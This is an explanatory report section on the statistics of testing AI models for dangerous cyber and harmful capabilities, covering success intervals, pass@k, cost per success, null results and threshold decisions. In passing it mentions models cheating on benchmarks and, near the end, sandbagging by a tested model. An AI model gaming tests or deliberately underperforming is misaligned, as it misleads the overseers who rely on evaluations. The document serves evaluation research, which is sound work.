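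Finally, graders make mistakes. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes a task from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, in which a model had to work out how long a route would take. The grader accepted the answer "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Even a good grader can be misleading when successes are rare. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of a model's solutions are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 solutions, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so only about 48% of the accepted solutions are correct. When successes are rare, someone should read the transcript of every apparent success, which takes little time because there are so few.

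To check thousands of runs, CAISI has AI reviewers compare each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The reviewers can also flag a solution as unintended. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

### How precisely a few runs measure the rate

Let n be the number of runs, c the number of genuine successes, and p the model's success probability under the test conditions. The observed success rate, c/n, estimates p. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, an evaluator can work out which values of p are compatible with the result.

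The *exact binomial interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range for the probability of success, p, at a chosen level of confidence, usually 95%. If c successes were observed, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which c or more successes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper limit is the value at which c or fewer would have that chance.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
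|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview in April: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview in May: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| A model that succeeds in 1 of 100 runs | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| A model that succeeds in 10 of 100 runs | 10% | 4.9% to 18% |

The intervals for the April and May versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would still occur about 37% of the time, so the doubled success rate is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The May version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, the range that the April version couldn't finish, which makes a real improvement more likely.

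Some popular methods give intervals that are too narrow. The textbook formula extends about two standard errors either side of the observed success rate, so 1 success in 100 runs gives a range from −1% to 3%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known success probabilities. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

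Bowyer and colleagues find that the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula, or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from 0.2% to 5.4% for 1 in 100. *Bootstrapping*, in which the evaluator repeatedly resamples the observed results, works poorly when there are few results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals from 15 results contained the true value only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. The exact interval still has an advantage for harmful tasks, because it contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever p is.

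Results vary a lot between runs, which increases the number of runs evaluators need. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many configurations, with five runs each, and found that about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

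All these intervals account only for random variation between runs, not for cheating, a faulty grader or a test network that is easier than a real one. If a task is misconfigured, a hundred runs give a narrow interval around the wrong success rate.

### The chance of at least one success

Someone who can retry needs to know the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

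pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

The evaluator doesn't know p, so the obvious approach is to replace it with the observed rate c/n. Chen and colleagues showed that the result is biased, and they proposed this estimator instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs the evaluator did, c is the number that succeeded, and k is the number of attempts of interest, which can't be larger than n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k runs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures.

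Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs. Those ten runs can form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the first formula gives 83%. That approach in effect allows the same failed run to appear several times in a group, so on average it underestimates pass@5.

The estimator is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which gives a pass@10 estimate of 100% because the only possible group of ten runs includes that success. With no successes, the estimate would have been 0%. An evaluator who reports pass@10 from ten runs at one task is therefore giving a yes-or-no answer as a percentage.

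Putting the limits of the interval for p into the first formula shows the uncertainty better. For Kimi K3, this gives a pass@10 between 2.5% and 99.7%. One success in 100 runs leaves pass@100 almost as uncertain, between 2.5% and 99.6%. The 63% figure is correct only if p is 1%, which one success in 100 runs can't establish.

Success rates also depend on test settings such as *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt, and 0.8 was best for 100 attempts, because more varied answers made it more likely that at least one would be right. An evaluator who chooses settings that work best for single attempts may therefore underestimate what someone could achieve by retrying.

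A related measure, written *pass^k*, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k. At p = 30%, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success and a 0.2% chance of five successes. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a thief who needs to get in once, while pass^k matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model repeatedly.

### What an average hides

Evaluators usually test a model on many tasks and report an average. Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time at each of ten tasks, and another always succeeds at one task and never at the other nine. Both have an average success rate of 10%. With ten attempts per task, the first model has a 65% chance of solving each task at least once, so its average pass@10 is 65%, while the second model's is still 10%. The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because putting the average success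 rate into the formula would give 65% for both models.

Real results fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying helped it much less than it would have on equally hard tasks.

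*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that using the average in this way can only overstate the benefit of retrying. It also shows that with unlimited attempts a model eventually solves exactly the tasks on which its success probability is above zero. But evaluators can't easily tell a very low probability from zero. In one of the paper's examples, two imaginary models have the same average success rate of 10% and the same correlation between attempts, but one would eventually solve every task while the other could never solve more than 53%.

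Retrying also raises the chance of success more slowly when tasks vary in difficulty. On a single task, a fixed number of further attempts halves the chance that every attempt has failed. Across tasks of widely varying difficulty, each halving can instead require multiplying the total number of attempts, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). The model solves the easy tasks first, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

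Training can raise a model's success rate while barely changing its pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after training that rewarded it for completing business tasks. Its average success rate on banking support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but with 20 attempts at each task, the two versions' overall results were almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. A user who gets one try would see a clear improvement, but it would barely show in a test of whether the model "can" do a task given enough tries.

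Milletarì and Kundu also warn against treating repeated runs as new tasks. If an evaluator tests M tasks with N runs each, and wants to know how well the model would do on similar tasks in general, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = (τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success probability differs between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness of single runs. More runs per task reduce only the q term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points. The Last Ones is a single task (M = 1), so more runs of it don't reduce the τ² term.

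Reporting results by task, or at least by difficulty, avoids much of the problem. On FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges without planted vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and never solved an Elite challenge, according to Irregular. A single average would hide both the failure on Elite challenges and the higher success rate on Hard than on Medium. The higher rate on Hard suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, shows how evaluators can estimate each item's difficulty from the results themselves.

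Researchers often call average pass@k "coverage". *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers "success rate" because "coverage" implies that each problem is either solved or not solved.

### What one success proves

Suppose that a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 100 runs, and a careful reader of the transcript finds nothing wrong. The success proves that the outcome is possible under those conditions, but it doesn't establish how often the model would succeed, since any rate from 0.03% to 5.4% is compatible with the result. It also doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to the solution, remembered a published one or happened to look in the right place. Nor does it show whether the model could repeat the success on the same system or a slightly different one.

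The evaluator should first verify the success by reading the whole transcript, confirming on the target system that the attack had the effect the grader reported, and looking for leaked answers and unintended help. It also helps to replay the model's actions on a fresh copy of the system. If the same actions work again, the success didn't depend on a temporary fault in the test.

Next, the evaluator should rerun that task many more times under the same conditions. If the true success probability is 10%, 29 new runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one more success. If it is 1%, the evaluator needs 299 runs for the same chance.

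The estimate should come from the new runs alone. If a model has a 1% chance of success per run on each of 100 tasks, and each task is run ten times, about ten tasks will produce at least one success. The observed rate on those tasks will be at least 10%, so an evaluator who selects them and reports their original rates will overstate the model's ability at least tenfold. New runs remove this error because their results were not used to select the tasks.

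Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the results causes the same kind of error. If three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 10% and get ten runs each, the best observed rate will be about 18% on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports rates for the strongest scaffold. This is a sensible way to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve, but when successes are few, the chosen scaffold's success rate also needs to be measured on fresh runs.

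The evaluator should then vary the conditions, preferably one at a time. Changing the machine names, passwords and network layout shows whether the model depends on details it has memorised. Testing it on a different system with the same kind of weakness shows whether the skill carries over. Changing the prompt, scaffold or budget may show that the 1% rate resulted from poor elicitation.

Restarting the model from partway through the successful run can also help. If it usually finishes from step 10 but almost never gets that far by itself, its difficulty is mostly in the earlier steps, and one hint from a human might make success common. If it still fails at many different points after the restart, the success probably needed good luck at many steps.

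### What a success costs

A low success rate may deter nobody if each attempt is cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two results from its own challenges, both with a recent model at the time:

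| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The second challenge looks easier by success rate, but each success costs more than four times as much as on the first. This is partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per run on the second challenge and 100 on the first, and failed runs often continue to the limit. An attacker might spend less per success by stopping runs sooner. If every success on the second challenge came before the run had cost $10, stopping all runs at $10 would reduce the expected cost per success to about $240.

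Models with similar success rates can also differ in cost. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests on Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of challenges, and the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a lower spending limit. Opus cost $3.18 per solved challenge, and DeepSeek cost $1.03.

Refusals can make a model's cost per success look low. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in all 11 others, a success rate of 9.4%. Because refusals cost almost nothing, its cost per solved challenge was $0.42, the lowest of any model. But the runs it didn't refuse may have been easier, so solving the rest might cost more.

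The expected cost is an average, and an unlucky attacker may have to pay much more. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 175 runs at the first of Irregular's challenges, costing roughly $670, and 71 runs at the second, costing roughly $2,850.

The estimates are also uncertain when they are based on few successes. Irregular doesn't state how many runs its percentages come from, but one success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. The exact interval for that success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, so the expected cost could be between about $190 and $38,000. An evaluator who reports a cost per success should also report the number of successes.

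### When a rare success is enough

Irregular concludes that when a slim chance of success has a manageable cost, the challenge "should be treated as practically solved". Irregular is a security company that sells evaluations, and its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes testing GPT-5 for OpenAI. It therefore has some commercial interest in a measure that makes rare successes look important. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it can be tested against different kinds of attacker.

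It holds up best for someone who can retry freely. A criminal who searches a downloaded copy of a program for weaknesses can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, and $224 is a small price for a working attack. Irregular also considers attackers who try many targets and don't care which they break into. The reason for a low success rate hardly matters to them. Trying a new target each time costs about $224 per success whether the model succeeds 1.7% of the time against every target, or always succeeds against 1.7% of targets and never against the rest.

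The difference matters to an attacker targeting one particular company. In the first case, repeated attempts will eventually work, but in the second, that company is probably among the 98.3% that the model can never break into.

An attacker who gets only one attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, however cheap the attempt is. Most attackers of live systems are somewhere between these extremes, because each failure brings some risk of detection. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign, and that the attacker otherwise tries again. The probability of succeeding before detection is

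P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The two terms in the denominator are the probability that an attempt ends the campaign by succeeding and the probability that it ends the campaign by alerting the defenders. An undetected failure leads to another attempt.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Model that succeeds 1.7% of the time | Model that succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (unlimited retries) | 100% | 100% |
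| 1% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 68% |
| 100% (a single attempt) | 1.7% | 30% |

With unlimited retries, both models succeed eventually, though the weaker one needs more attempts on average. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, the weaker model is stopped about three times out of four, while the stronger one is barely affected. Irregular accepts that its measure is less relevant when a failed attempt can expose the attacker or close the way in, as it might for a state attacking a well-defended system. Calling a task "practically solved" is therefore misleading unless the attacker can tolerate many failures.

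The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is usually easy in hacking, but it is harder for someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure and gets sixty different answers, one of which is right. Chen and colleagues gave one version of Codex 100 attempts at each programming problem. At least one attempt was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but when the researchers picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average probability, without running the tests, they were right on only 44.5%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes how a change in sampling can make correct answers more common and still lead to worse choices, if the most common wrong answer gains even more.

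The cost of checking can then exceed the cost of running the model. At a success rate of 1.7%, an actor has to check about 59 answers on average to find a correct one. If each check is a laboratory experiment that costs $1,000, the expected cost per success is about $59,000 instead of $224. The person running the experiments also needs enough skill to tell whether an experiment failed because the procedure was wrong or because they carried it out badly.

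## What can be said when no run succeeds

A single success in a hundred runs shows that a model can succeed at a task. If every run fails, the model may never do the task, or it may need more attempts than the test allowed. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the success rate. For harmful tasks this limit is often too high to be reassuring, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer runs.

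### The upper limit after n failures

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*.

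| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% fails every run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on a task where its true success rate is 0.5%. The one who does 100 runs has a 61% chance of seeing only failures, and might report that the model "cannot" do the task. The one who does 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing at least one success, and might report that it "can".

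After zero successes the lower limit is always 0%, so evaluators usually allow the full 5% chance of error at the upper end. The exact intervals in the previous section allowed 2.5% at each end, which would raise the upper limit after ten failures from 26% to 31%. Even with a limit of 26%, a model that fails all ten of AISI's usual runs on a cyber range could have nearly the same success rate as Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs in April.

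The limit is even less reassuring if an attacker can retry. If the true success rate were at the upper limit, another n runs would produce at least one success with 95% probability, whatever n is. That estimate is pessimistic. An evaluator who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would put the chance at about 50%.

To show that an attacker's chance of any success is below 5%, even at the upper limit, an evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker will make, all of them failures. The lone criminal with $1,000 from the section on elicitation could afford 11 runs at The Last Ones, so the evaluator would need about 640 failures in a row, costing about $55,000. Meeting the same standard for the criminal group with $100,000 would cost about $5.8 million.

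### Which conditions the limit covers

The formula assumes that future runs will match the test runs in task, model version, prompt, scaffold and budget. With the 10-million-token budget discussed earlier, Mythos Preview would probably have failed a thousand runs in a row at The Last Ones, giving an upper limit of 0.3%. More failed runs would lower the limit but wouldn't show that the budget was too small.

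Small changes in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small open-weight models give harmful answers to a request. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past refusals. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. The models had been safety-trained, so the wording probably affected their willingness more than their skill. But a limit based on the original wording would have been about ten thousand times too low for the reworded request.

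### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate success rates that are too small to measure with full runs, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their *milestone method* divides a task into stages that the model has to complete in order. The evaluator starts the model at each stage as if it had completed all the earlier ones, measures how often it completes that stage, and multiplies the results:

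P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₖ given all earlier milestones)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the model reaches each one in 1 of 20 attempts, so it completes the whole task in 1 of 400. A hundred full runs would all fail 78% of the time, and about 95 of them would end before the first milestone and give no information about the second. The evaluator could instead run each stage 100 times with roughly the same total resources. The chance that at least one stage would have no successes would then be only about 1%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) simulated this example ten million times and found that the estimate from separate stages had a variance 9.5 times lower than the estimate from full runs.

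They also tested the method on real models, using ten small tasks for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both fairly weak by current standards. The tasks included debugging a script and following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When a full run counted as a success only if the model had reached every milestone in order, the method's interval contained the measured rate on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten, and the method had underestimated the model in all seven.

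Grading by milestones misses successes that take a different route. In one task, the milestones included a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In others, a model could skip a milestone or get past it by guessing. Grading by the final answer is more realistic because an attacker cares only about the outcome, and underestimating a dangerous skill is a worse error than overestimating it. Milestones suit tasks whose steps have only one sensible order, such as downloading wallet software, creating a wallet and then generating an address. Attacks on large networks can usually take more than one route.

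The starting point of each stage is another source of error. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the model completed every milestone in 1% of full runs. Only 7 of 100 runs reached the first milestone, and their work was poor. Starting the second stage from that work gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%.

### Counting the bits of an expert's help

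If a model never reaches some milestone, the product is zero and the milestones don't help the evaluator. Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N* for this case. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that should make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first action counts as 1 bit and the third as about 3.6 bits. If the help totals B bits, the estimated probability that the model would succeed alone is 2^(−B).

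A model that needs a lot of help is probably further from succeeding alone, so the bit count is somewhat useful as a rough measure of progress. But it doesn't convert into a success rate, because every step adds at least 1 bit, even if the model's first proposal is always right. A model that reliably completes a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024. An evaluator could also add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, until it needed as many bits as a hard task. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula based on the bit count alone could be right for both.

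On all ten tasks, the estimate from expert best-of-N was below the measured success rate. Højmark et al. proposed an alternative, the *expert completion ratio*. At each step, the expert finds the share of the N proposals that would make progress, then continues with the best one. The estimate is the product of these shares over all the steps. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Full runs that reached every milestone | Full runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate | Expert completion ratio |
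|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Calculating gas volumes | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Trail of puzzles | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Modifying a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The completion ratio comes much closer than the bit count, but it was still far too low for the gas volumes. It assumes that a model never recovers from a proposal the expert rejects, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their mistakes. It also depends on the expert's judgement.

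As another fallback, Phuong and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to a complete human-written solution. This is a lower limit on the success rate, since the model might succeed in some other way, so a low value doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Højmark et al. concluded that nobody should use any of these methods except full runs for critical decisions.

### Whether later methods do better

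Researchers have since found more efficient ways to estimate rare outputs, but mainly for short answers. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator alters the prompts or the model so that the rare output appears more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from an altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 20% divided by 2,000, or 0.01%. Seeing one such answer from the original model would take 10,000 samples on average.

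In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always produce zero successes. They tested importance sampling on very small models with at most four layers, for single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 model calls per estimate, importance sampling outperformed a method that extrapolated from the models' internal calculations, and both outperformed ordinary sampling.

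Angell and colleagues altered the model instead of the prompts. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples. Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

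Importance sampling still gives an estimate of zero if the altered model never completes an attack either. The models in this study mostly failed to produce harmful answers because they refused. An alteration that weakens refusals can overcome this, but it wouldn't supply a missing skill. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and relies on another AI model to judge the answers.

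Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used results from many tasks to predict success over more attempts than they had made. They assumed that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They made more of their attempts on the hardest tasks, since results on easy tasks help little in predicting success over a thousand attempts. Their predictions for programming, mathematics and harmful requests were closer to the true results than those of earlier methods.

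Their approach assumes that attempts are independent, and they couldn't check it for probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. It also assumes that every task has some chance of success, so it predicts that the model will eventually solve all of them and can't identify a task that the model will never do.

None of these studies tested long tasks in which a model acts over many steps, the problem Phuong and colleagues set out to solve. Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling could extend to conversations with several turns but leave that for future work. Full runs are still the most reliable evidence for a long cyberattack, and milestones can supplement them if the attack has few alternative routes.

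### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict how a model will respond to the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. The method starts with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour being tested for. Even if no response in the test was harmful, some prompts will have had a higher probability of producing a harmful response than others.

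Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then use the formula for larger values of n. Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4 as the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000, and under the formula each further tenfold increase also multiplies it by two-thirds. At 100,000 prompts it is about 1.8, so the worst prompt would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A test that sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would very probably not have found the behaviour.

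Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and earlier versions of both from before their final training. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set-ups, 72% were that close and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

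The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes users will send the same kinds of prompt as the evaluator did, but attackers adapt their prompts to what works. The tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, far short of billions of prompts. Each forecast also depends on only ten values, so a lucky or unlucky choice of prompts can change it a lot.

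For a claim of inability, the bigger problem is that the method needs probabilities above zero. An evaluator can calculate the probability of a known short answer, but a 32-step attack has no single correct transcript, so the evaluator has to estimate the probability of success from runs. If every prompt fails in every run, the evaluator has no values to extrapolate from.

### How much a null result proves

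An upper limit doesn't state how far a run of failures should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that look for harmful outputs and find none. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model's rate of harmful outputs is p₁, or that it is a lower and more acceptable p₀. After n harmless results, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

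Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Suppose a test has 520 prompts, as the popular benchmark AdvBench does, and no run succeeds. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who thought them equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is about 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 prompts in the first case, 4,602 in the second, and about 46,000 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

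A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. With 520 prompts, it is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the higher rate is 1%, but weaker when that rate is below about 0.13%.

These figures also hold only if every prompt is an independent trial. Many benchmarks consist of variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Likewise, an expert who spends a day adapting one prompt after another has done one trial, even if they tried a hundred prompts.

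The same formula works for a skilled attempt to draw out a behaviour, if p₁ and p₀ stand for how often the attempt succeeds against a dangerous model and an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, but if they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur stresses that these rates are illustrative and don't describe any real procedure. The benchmark calculations also use assumed rates.

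To find out how often a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, an evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the skill. Medical laboratories similarly run tests on samples they know are positive. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The password-locked models in the section on refusal could serve as positive controls.

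The results on The Last Ones show why the control's success rate matters. The best model in the comparison with Kimi K3 finished in 7 of 10 runs. A model with a 70% success rate would fail all ten runs only about 6 times in a million, so ten failures by a new model would be excellent evidence that it is weaker than the best model. If the only control were Kimi K3, which finished in 1 of 10 runs, a new model with the same 10% success rate would fail all ten runs 35% of the time.

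A positive control also reveals broken tests. AISI's misconfigured task was impossible to solve, so no number of failures on it would have been evidence that a model lacked the skill. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all twelve runs, which shows that the range is solvable and makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there much more informative. When no model has the skill yet, a human expert can confirm that the task and its grader work, but not that the scaffold would let a capable model succeed. No control rules out sandbagging, because the tested model may deliberately underperform even if the control did not.

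### What "cannot" may mean

By Kaur's calculation, a null result is almost no evidence that a model would fail under every possible form of elicitation, because a model with a rare or well-hidden skill would probably have failed the test too. An evaluator who writes "cannot" can responsibly mean only that the success rate is very likely too low to matter for particular attackers with the tools and budgets they could realistically have. To support that claim, the evaluator needs enough runs given how many attempts those attackers could make, sincere attempts by the model, elicitation at least as good as the attackers', and some evidence that a capable model would have passed.

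Full runs of the dangerous task are often too expensive, so developers who want to show that a model is safe because it lacks a skill make an *argument from inability* based on an easier *proxy task*. If the model can't do the proxy task even with thorough elicitation, it presumably can't do the harder task either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out such an argument for cyberattacks.

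Testing on an easier proxy task also takes fewer runs. Suppose a success rate of 0.1% on the real attack would be dangerous. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate is lower takes about 3,000 runs, all of them failures. But if any model that succeeds at least that often on the attack would pass the proxy at least 10% of the time, 29 runs on the proxy, all failures, are enough for the same confidence.

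The link between the two tasks is strongest when the proxy is a step that every successful attack must include, because a model can't complete the attack more often than it completes a necessary step. But the milestone experiments show that evaluators can easily be wrong about which steps are necessary. An attacker may also do the difficult step themselves and leave the rest to the model, so the model's failure at that step doesn't limit what they can achieve together.

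Evaluators also use proxies to show that a model has a skill. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a test with multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. A high score sets a lower limit on the dangerous knowledge that a model would show without its safeguards. A low score would support an argument that the model can't do the harmful task only if the task required knowing the answers.

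The gap in difficulty between the proxy and the real task is a safety margin against better elicitation, later improvements and mistakes in the test. For example, a proxy that takes an expert 5 hours leaves a fourfold margin below The Last Ones, which takes about 20. But when AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could reliably complete rose about sevenfold. An evaluator who had used the smaller limit would have needed more than a fourfold margin, even if the models had never improved.

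## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. The developer can't determine from test results alone whether a new model has reached this threshold. Someone has to choose which tasks to test, how often the model must succeed, how much to allow for attackers who get better performance from the model than the evaluator did, and how large a risk of error to accept.

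Any of these choices can reverse the decision. As the section on elicitation described, a larger token budget raised the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. The first figure is below the eight-hour threshold and the second is above it. A developer with only the small-budget result would have to allow for at least a fourfold gain from better elicitation to conclude that the threshold had been reached.

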